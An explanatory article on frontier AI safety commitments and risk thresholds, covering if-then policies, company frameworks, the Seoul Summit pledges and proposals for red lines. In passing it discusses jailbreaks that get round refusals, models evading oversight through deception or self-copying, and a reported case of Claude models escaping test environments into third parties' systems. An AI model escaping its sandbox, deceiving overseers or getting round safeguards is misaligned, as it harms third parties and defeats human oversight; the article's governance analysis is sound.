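# Frontier AI Safety Commitments and Intolerable Risk Thresholds

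## What a risk threshold is and where the idea came from

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises about how companies and governments will handle the gravest risks of frontier AI. Frontier AI means general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Most of these promises rely on thresholds. A threshold is a point chosen in advance at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable. A day later, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on thresholds of their own. The idea was then a little over a year old, and three companies already had policies based on it.

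### Likelihood, severity and the kinds of threshold

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both have an expected toll of ten deaths, but they call for different precautions. Frontier safety commitments are about harms on the scale of 10,000 deaths. A risk of harm that large is a severe risk, and it is an intolerable risk if a company or government says it will not accept the risk without adequate mitigation.

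In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, defined the scale of such harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and which would not have happened without it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses nearly the same figures but includes grave injuries alongside deaths. Both definitions specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely it must be before anyone acts.

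A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. A developer might, for example, commit to keeping the chance that its model causes a thousand deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the same probability as one a company might select for one of its upper risk tiers. A risk threshold can also limit how much a model may raise the likelihood of a harm above its present level. Both kinds of threshold require someone to estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has no historical record.

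Developers have mostly relied instead on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, such as guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, but one that testers can evaluate more easily. The proxy is imperfect because the danger of a given capability also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards surround it. A capability threshold expressed as a number is still not a risk threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy set one at 50% success on a list of tasks related to autonomous self-replication, which measures test performance rather than the probability of harm.

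A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model, such as 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed the limit, and an auditor with the right records can check. The threshold is an even cruder proxy for risk, since two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ a good deal in what they can do. It suits a law that has to identify which models to examine more closely.

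A threat model describes how a capability could lead to harm, naming the actor, the steps and the result. In a common one, a person with little training wants to start an epidemic, uses an AI model to get laboratory advice he could not have got elsewhere, and releases a pathogen. Much depends on whether the advice was available elsewhere. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with a stated baseline, such as internet search, and marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk that already exists. The choice of baseline can decide the result. In 2023, Anthropic measured against search engines and textbooks and explicitly excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. Including them would have let each developer excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

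### The if-then form

Most safety commitments tie a capability threshold to a set of safeguards. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before deployment or development can proceed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on the major AI companies to lay out these "if-then" commitments until regulation was complete. Such commitments are still a key part of company policies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

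Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. He worries that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that a novice could build one. His "tripwire capability" is therefore the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can.

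The rule about storage matters because refusals alone are a weak defence. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Karnofsky saw no guarantee that anyone would solve this problem within a particular time. Even if a model were jailbreak-proof, a malicious person who obtained its weights could undo the refusal training.

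Timing is also a problem, because a developer that waits for the tripwire itself will already hold a model it has promised not to store. Karnofsky concluded that the commitment likely means pausing development once warning signs appear. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) contains a similar remedy, deliberately low "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early. The margin of safety is the gap between the level that triggers action and the level at which one expects harm.

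Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon can sign the same commitment as people who think those capabilities are far off or imaginary. Painter (2025) made this case in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, writing as policy director of METR, a non-profit that develops tests for dangerous capabilities. Painter argued that sceptics have no reason to object, because the policy requires no intervention if they are right.

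That is true only if the tests work. False alarms burden even a sceptic who is right, and everybody is at risk if the tests miss a dangerous capability. METR conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early warning signs reliably without constantly sounding false alarms. Developers had been arguing that their models were safe because they failed at dangerous tasks, but by February 2025 Painter was worried that it was getting hard to write tasks the models failed. METR had spent months devising AI research problems that would take a skilled person eight hours, and found that models did roughly as well on them as people did in their first two hours. A developer whose model passes every test can no longer argue that the model is incapable of harm, and has to show that its safeguards hold.

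### Triggers and bans

Karnofsky's example permits a model that could advise a weapon-maker, as long as the safeguards are in place. Public debate often misses this condition, as the reception of OpenAI's first framework illustrates.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI planned to score each model before and after mitigation. It would deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

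A model would score high if, before any safeguards, it gave enough help for someone with an introductory biology course to create a biological threat. OpenAI would have to tighten security against theft of the model, but could release it if refusals and monitoring brought the score down to medium. If the score stayed at high, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not yet release it. Development would also have to stop only if the score after mitigation was critical. The post-mitigation score represents residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it alone determines whether OpenAI may release the model or continue developing it.

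Two days after OpenAI published the framework, the newspaper Dawn (2023) reported that only models with a risk score of "medium" or below could be deployed. It left out that this was the "post-mitigation" score, which made a rule about safeguards read like a ban on capable models. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was less accurate. It reported that OpenAI would not release any model that scored high before mitigation or medium after it, but the framework contains neither rule.

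The phrase "red line" is also confusing because it is used in two senses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints, where a red line must never be crossed. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a developer whose system crosses a red line must pause and work out how to make the system safe before continuing. Painter's term "conditional redlines" is clearer.

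Still, a threshold that triggers safeguards can amount to a ban. If a developer promises not to proceed without adequate safeguards, it can't proceed until someone knows how to build them. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed up the development of such a model, because the protective measures it would need were very far from anything available. How restrictive such a threshold is therefore depends on the state of safety research as much as on the wording.

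### From METR's proposal to the first company frameworks

METR, then called ARC Evals, formulated the idea in early 2023 with advice from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others. It wanted each developer to specify which model capabilities the developer would be unprepared to handle safely, and to set these out in a "responsible scaling policy". Scaling here means making models more capable, through more computation or better methods. In its account, published on 26 September 2023, METR wrote that a good policy should cover limits (the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

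METR edited the page that October, after readers worried that it was offering such policies in place of regulation. In the edited text, it states that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It also allows an exception in some scenarios for a developer that believes other companies' scaling already poses unacceptable risks and has exhausted every other way of preventing them. That developer may continue scaling, but must tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. The exception is there because a pause by careful developers may leave the field to careless ones, but it also weakens the commitment most when competition is intense.

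Anthropic had published the first company policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and thanked ARC Evals for its help. The company modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program is ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are too unreliable, or too close to what a search engine offers, to be of much use to an attacker. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

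Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It stated that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models". It also admitted that the biosafety analogy is weak in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels cover specific existing pathogens, while the upper AI levels cover systems that nobody has built.

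The British government took up the idea within weeks. Its Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In its response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

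On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes*, a catalogue of practices that companies might adopt. It advised them to set thresholds in advance, attach mitigations to each, assess the residual risk, inform governments when a model met a threshold, and prepare to pause. The catalogue used "risk thresholds" to mean limits tied to dangerous capabilities, so the terminology was imprecise from the start. Its most demanding suggestion was that thresholds should include observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The government doubted that this was fully achievable because the science of evaluation was so new, and it did not require companies to adopt any of the practices.

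OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. DeepMind's thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. According to the current version of the framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces in part, DeepMind sets these levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

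### Four questions for each case

These promises differ so much that they are hard to compare as written. The same four questions, close to METR's five components, apply to any of them.

1. What harm does the company or government name? A number of deaths, a likelihood and a threat model give outsiders something to examine. The word "catastrophic" on its own gives them very little.
2. How would anyone detect a breach? Testers need an observation they can agree on, and they need to draw out what the model can really do. Anthropic in 2023 counted a model as ASL-3 even if it reached the dangerous capability only after additional work costing less than 1% of its total training cost.
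3. What follows from a breach? The answer may be stronger safeguards, a delayed release, a halt to development or only a notice to a government, and there may be an exception for what competitors do.
4. Who decides? Anthropic required its board to approve changes to the 2023 policy after consulting its Long Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors. OpenAI created an internal Safety Advisory Group to assist its leadership and board. Under both arrangements, the company that stood to gain from releasing a model also ruled on whether the model had crossed the line.

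## What the companies promised at Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the first day, a virtual session for world leaders and selected company representatives, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a summary by the Washington think tank CSIS. That day the two governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a short text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

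Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government press release that lists them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, called the agreement a world first. Four more companies joined later: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and MiniMax and 01.ai, both Chinese. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, found their names in a UK government update of 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

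The Commitments are voluntary. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already made non-binding safety pledges to the White House in 2023, as SecurityWeek pointed out. At Seoul the companies went further and promised to say in advance at what point they would stop. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks, according to METR's count.

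### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which consists of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In the preamble, the companies affirm a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming (hiring people to find a model's flaws by attacking it) and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do. The thresholds appear in the numbered paragraphs, and the most important details are mostly in paragraphs II and IV.

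The other six paragraphs are mostly about method and openness. In paragraph I the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the life cycle, taking into account what a model can do, where they will deploy it and how well the safeguards work. In paragraph III they promise to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. In paragraph V they promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this, and in paragraph VI to assign people and resources to it.

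In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the commitments. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, defined as the government of the country where it is headquartered. Under paragraph VIII, each company explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

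The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, and each time the company decides what is appropriate. It matters most in paragraph I, where companies must assess a model before deploying it but need to assess it before and during training only "as appropriate". The phrase also qualifies their use of outside evaluations, home governments' role in setting thresholds, and the sharing of withheld details.

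### Setting the threshold

In paragraph II the companies promise to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promise to assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. The rest of the paragraph uses "should" instead of "will". Companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, align them with international agreements that bind their home governments, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The explanation and examples would be the most useful part for an outsider checking a company's decision, but the companies promised them in the weaker form.

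A definition at the end of the text allows companies to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. One company could therefore set its threshold where a model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, and another where the model adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty attack. A third could set it where testers can get past the model's refusals within a day, and a fourth where anonymous users gain access. This flexibility probably made it easier for sixteen very different companies to agree on one text, but it also makes their thresholds hard to compare. In the government's press release, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for thresholds that would be "interoperable" across companies and countries, but the Commitments do not require this.

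*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* said it was unclear whether the companies' capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level, and the Commitments don't settle the matter. They put no number on "severe", and the phrase "would be deemed intolerable" doesn't specify who decides. The law firm Freshfields told clients in its summary that each company would publish the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable. That is the natural reading, because the text gives no government the power to approve or reject a threshold.

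The definitions also require that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This constrains companies, but less than the British government's 2023 suggestion that several observers with the same information should reach the same conclusion. A threshold arguably meets the Seoul standard even if only the company's own staff can assess it, using data only they hold.

It is also unclear which models the Commitments cover. They apply only to frontier AI, so a signatory whose best model trails its rivals' models could argue that the promises about thresholds do not yet apply to any of its models. A model may also stop counting as frontier AI when newer ones overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

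### What happens at the threshold

Under Paragraph IV, each company sets out what it will do if a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds. This must include a process for developing and deploying the model further only if the company assesses that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. In the text's best-known promise, the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy.

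Press accounts tended to leave out the promise not to *develop* such a model. *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), an agency report in The Star, said the companies had committed to not deploying a system whose risks they could not contain. The promise not to develop is more demanding, because a company bound only by a rule on deployment could go on making a dangerous model more capable. But it takes effect late, because a company usually finds out that a model has crossed a capability threshold by testing it, when the model already exists. The company can still stop work on that model, or decline to train a successor that it expects to be more dangerous. The Commitments do not require it to delete the weights. Karnofsky's if-then example was stricter, since it barred a developer from even storing a model it could not secure.

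Paragraph IV of the Seoul pledges permits any capability whose risk the company adequately mitigates, although the word "intolerable" suggests a prohibition. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, read the promise as conditional when he welcomed the companies' commitment to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* places the pledges in the tradition of the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which may be right despite this condition.

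Paragraphs II and IV of the Commitments use thresholds in ways that are not always compatible. In paragraph II, a threshold is the point at which safeguards become necessary. In paragraph IV, it is the level that risk must stay below once the safeguards are in place. Both uses work if the threshold is an estimate of risk, because safeguards can lower the estimate. They conflict if the threshold is a capability, because refusal training and monitoring make a dangerous capability harder for users to reach but do not remove it from the model. A company with capability thresholds must therefore replace the comparison in paragraph IV with a judgement that its safeguards are adequate, and the Commitments include no measure of adequacy.

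### Two honest companies

Suppose two signatories, Alder and Birch, have trained equally capable models. Both test their models with the same 100 questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, and both have set their capability threshold at 50 correct answers. Each model gets 62. Under paragraph II both companies have found a breach, and under paragraph III both add safeguards: refusal training, a filter that blocks suspicious conversations, and identity checks on users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies usually test capabilities before mitigation and analyse residual risk afterwards, often with red-teaming. Alder and Birch do the same, and in each company's red-teaming exercise, 10 of 200 attempts to extract dangerous instructions succeed.

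Both companies now have to decide under paragraph IV. Repeating the laboratory test would not help, because each model would still score about 62 with the filter off and the refusals bypassed. So they estimate the risk instead. Both have said they will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that their model leads to an attack that kills a thousand people, and both believe the chance would be 1 in 1,000 without safeguards.

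Alder assumes that 5% of real attackers will get through, as in the red-teaming result. Its residual risk is then 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half its limit, so it releases the model. Birch assumes that 20% will eventually get through, because real attackers will try many times and share whatever works. Its residual risk is then 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, so it holds its model back. Both companies have kept their promise, but they made different assumptions about how many attackers would succeed, and their tests could not show which was right.

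They might also differ over the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a company state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep this separate from the indicators it uses to track a model. The Seoul text does not require a figure. If Alder and Birch had published only their test threshold and a promise of adequate safeguards, outsiders could not tell whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

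Alder and Birch could also disagree about the baseline. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, Alder may count only the marginal risk of its own release and find it close to zero. Birch may count every attack in which its model would play a part. The Commitments refer to risks "posed by a model or system", which can fairly be read either way.

If Alder published its weights, anyone who downloaded the model could strip out the refusals and run it without the filter, so the 5% figure would no longer apply. Some of the signatories do release their models this way. In the government's press release, Meta advertised Llama 3 as open source and the Technology Innovation Institute said it was committed to open-sourcing its language models. The condition "if mitigations cannot be applied" is much more likely to arise for a company that publishes its weights than for one that keeps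 them private.

Birch still has a model it cannot sell. It may conclude that the model stays under the limit if it is kept well guarded inside the company, and so continue developing it and use it for research. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it unfortunate that the commitments don't mention such internal deployment, since much of the risk may come from companies using AI to develop AI.

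Birch can also move the threshold. The preamble allows a company's approach to "evolve" as the science does, provided that the company publishes the change and its reasons. This covers loosening a threshold as well as tightening it, even after the company has seen a model's results. If Birch raises its limit to 1 in 4,000 and explains why, its estimate of 1 in 5,000 is acceptable and it can release the model the next day. Some such clause is reasonable, because companies were setting thresholds with immature tests and would have been foolish to make them permanent. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the company was "particularly glad" of the emphasis on refining approaches.

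### Support, criticism and replies

The government's press release included endorsements from 22 people outside government, many of them executives of the signatories. The independent supporters mostly saw the Commitments as a first step. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Beth Barnes of METR was pleased that so many parties had agreed to set red lines. Bengio thought that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, hoped the Commitments would lay the foundation for domestic law.

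Critics mainly objected that nobody could enforce the pledge. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that companies could violate such policies without serious repercussions, and that the profit motive would weaken even good intentions. It accepted that the pledge, if companies honoured it, would largely achieve what campaigners for these policies had wanted, and concluded that they should now focus on binding law.

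A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries commented on the newsletter that breaking one has serious consequences. The company looks hypocritical to regulators and to its own employees. It may face claims for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to promote a product, or for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. These deterrents are real, but most of them work only if somebody notices the breach. According to the forum post, hardly anyone read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them, so a company might publish a meaningless one without people noticing. The post still called the Commitments "the best possible commitment" short of every company adopting one specific policy. It also acknowledged that the two crucial matters, where the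 thresholds lie and whether the safeguards suffice, are hard to write into a commitment.

*Seoul's Global AI Summit*, an article by the campaign group ControlAI, found the content "broadly good", with nothing conspicuously weak or missing. The group wanted governments to assess what the companies produced, tell them when it fell short and make the obligations law. On the day of the announcement, Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, had argued in LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024) that a law must not be out of date by the time it appears, and that ministers first needed to understand the risks, which the summits were helping them to do. This is a reasonable argument for waiting to legislate, but it does not answer ControlAI's demand for assessment, because a government needs no new law to read a company's framework and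 call it inadequate.

Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought it problematic for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. Defenders could point to paragraph II, which calls for outside input, though companies need to seek it from governments only as appropriate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the signatories, came close to agreeing with Bennett. He told reporters in Seoul that he had asked everyone he met what safety was and got a different answer each time. He said companies alone would not arrive at a consensus, and "if you did, I doubt it would be the correct one". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six of the signatories, including Anthropic, agreed in September 2026 to a White House plan that adds independent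 audits but is also voluntary.

The vagueness of the text had consequences in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published no detailed information about its safety tests for over a month, according to TIME. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, made the same charge in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

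The lawmakers could rely on the promise of public transparency in paragraph VII and on the preamble, where the companies affirm that they will report what their models can do. Google could answer that paragraph I requires it to assess a model before deployment but not to publish the assessment by then, and that the only date in the text is for publishing a framework. The lawmakers had the stronger argument about the spirit of the promise, but Google's reading of the wording was at least arguable, and the Commitments give nobody the authority to decide between them.

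## What governments promised at Seoul and what followed

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and South Korea. China sent officials to Seoul and joined that day's safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign. The ministers planned to identify shared thresholds for frontier AI and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They do not appear to have produced a shared threshold by then or since.

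### "Severe" risks and an "ambition"

Thresholds appear twice in the statement, in paragraph 1.2 and near the end in W3. In 1.2 the ministers acknowledge a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They mean to share this role with companies, civil society, academics and other countries. They list what an assessor might consider, including what a model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how many people it reaches.

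In paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, the ministers name two dangers. A model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. For weapons the ministers mention only a model's capability, but for oversight they write "capability or propensity". The difference makes sense because a terrorist already has the intent and needs only a capable model, whereas a model that could evade oversight but never tends to is much less dangerous. Propensity is harder to test for than capability, since testers have to find out how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

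Neither description is precise enough to use as a threshold. "Meaningfully assist" could mean saving a trained chemist a week of library research or guiding a novice all the way to a working weapon. The ministers left such questions for later. In W3, they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. A government could have met this commitment by holding a few meetings, even if it proposed nothing. Even complete success would have produced only proposals, which other governments could have rejected.

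The AI Seoul Summit ministers also chose a weaker word than the companies, writing "severe" where the companies had written "intolerable". A threshold for severe risk marks where a model would be dangerous without safeguards. It does not specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place, or what a government would do if too much remained. Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, described the difference in the UK government press release, saying that companies were establishing "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers did not promise to enforce either kind of threshold, and in paragraph 1.5 they reaffirmed that developers have a particular responsibility for the safety of their systems.

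A shared threshold for severe risk would still have been useful, because the companies could set their own thresholds anywhere. If governments had agreed on what counts as meaningful help with a weapon, outsiders could have asked every company whether its model gave that much help and, if so, why its safeguards were good enough.

### Consultation, Paris and the safety institutes

Much of the follow-up took place at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of rich democracies. It opened a public consultation in July 2024 and surveyed experts that autumn. In *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD told participants that their answers would inform further research, analysis and products. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The consultation drew 45 participants. In the survey,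 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
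| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability | 1.13 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds between them | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts largely agreed on what makes a good threshold and on who should not set it alone. They had no collective view on whether crossing a risk threshold should strictly rule out deployment (the mean response was zero). Private-sector respondents were less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive and note that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have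 made thresholds look more popular than they are.

The ministers had said they would identify thresholds. The 13 questions in the survey that followed covered what thresholds are for, who should set them and how, but not where any threshold should lie. It was sensible to settle those matters first, but when the survey closed in mid-October, the Paris summit was less than four months away.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour side event for experts. Its first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?" The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), recalled the ambition agreed at Seoul by 27 countries and the EU, whose ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by that week.

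The OECD later published an account of the discussions, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which shares its main title with a 2024 paper. The American aviation regulator sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. Some participants thought a similar figure would be hard to set for frontier AI because the systems are new, keep changing and have a vast range of uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Participants noticed that developers often set thresholds in the same three areas: CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. The account ends with a list of open questions, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold, which the companies had answered at Seoul.

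Six months after Paris, Schuett and colleagues still wrote that it was unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. The group included Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI division, so this is close to an official assessment of what governments set out to do at Seoul.

In paragraph 1.6 of the AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers also planned for their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to share good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work together on testing guidelines. The institutes now have an international network, which would be a natural place to agree on thresholds, though testing a model is a different job from deciding how dangerous it is allowed to be. Henry de Zoete, who directs the British institute, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that it does not certify models or give them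 a yes or a no, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

### Prohibitions instead of thresholds

Two months before Seoul, a group of Western and Chinese scientists had proposed something more direct. In the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, from March 2024, they drew five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues list. No AI system should

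- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance,
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly,
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons,
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, or
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four lines.

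The overlap with the ministers' two dangers is large, although the ministers left out cyberattacks. The difference is whether safeguards can make a capability acceptable. In the survey, Schuett and colleagues defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations. Under such a rule, the imaginary companies Alder and Birch would have had nothing to argue about, since it would no longer matter whether 5% or 20% of attackers get past the safeguards. But nobody could keep the model for good uses either. A model capable enough in virology to help a terrorist may also be valuable to vaccine researchers, and a strict red line would forbid it even in a locked laboratory.

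Prohibitions also leave a measurement problem. Somebody has to decide what "substantially", "unduly" and "serious" mean, as with "meaningfully" in the ministers' text. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into third parties' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Scientists and officials could argue for months over whether such incidents cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks, because the answer depends on how much harm they did and on whether a model that has broken into one system should count as able to do something much worse.

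The campaign for prohibitions grew in 2025. On 22 September, during the UN General Assembly, two research groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have them in operation by then with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize. The signatories also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

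The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include bans on giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches, on deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and on developing systems that nobody can immediately shut down. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but one of their examples is an ordinary if-then commitment, OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Mixing absolute and conditional limits has probably helped the campaign attract signatures, but governments drafting a treaty would have to choose between them.

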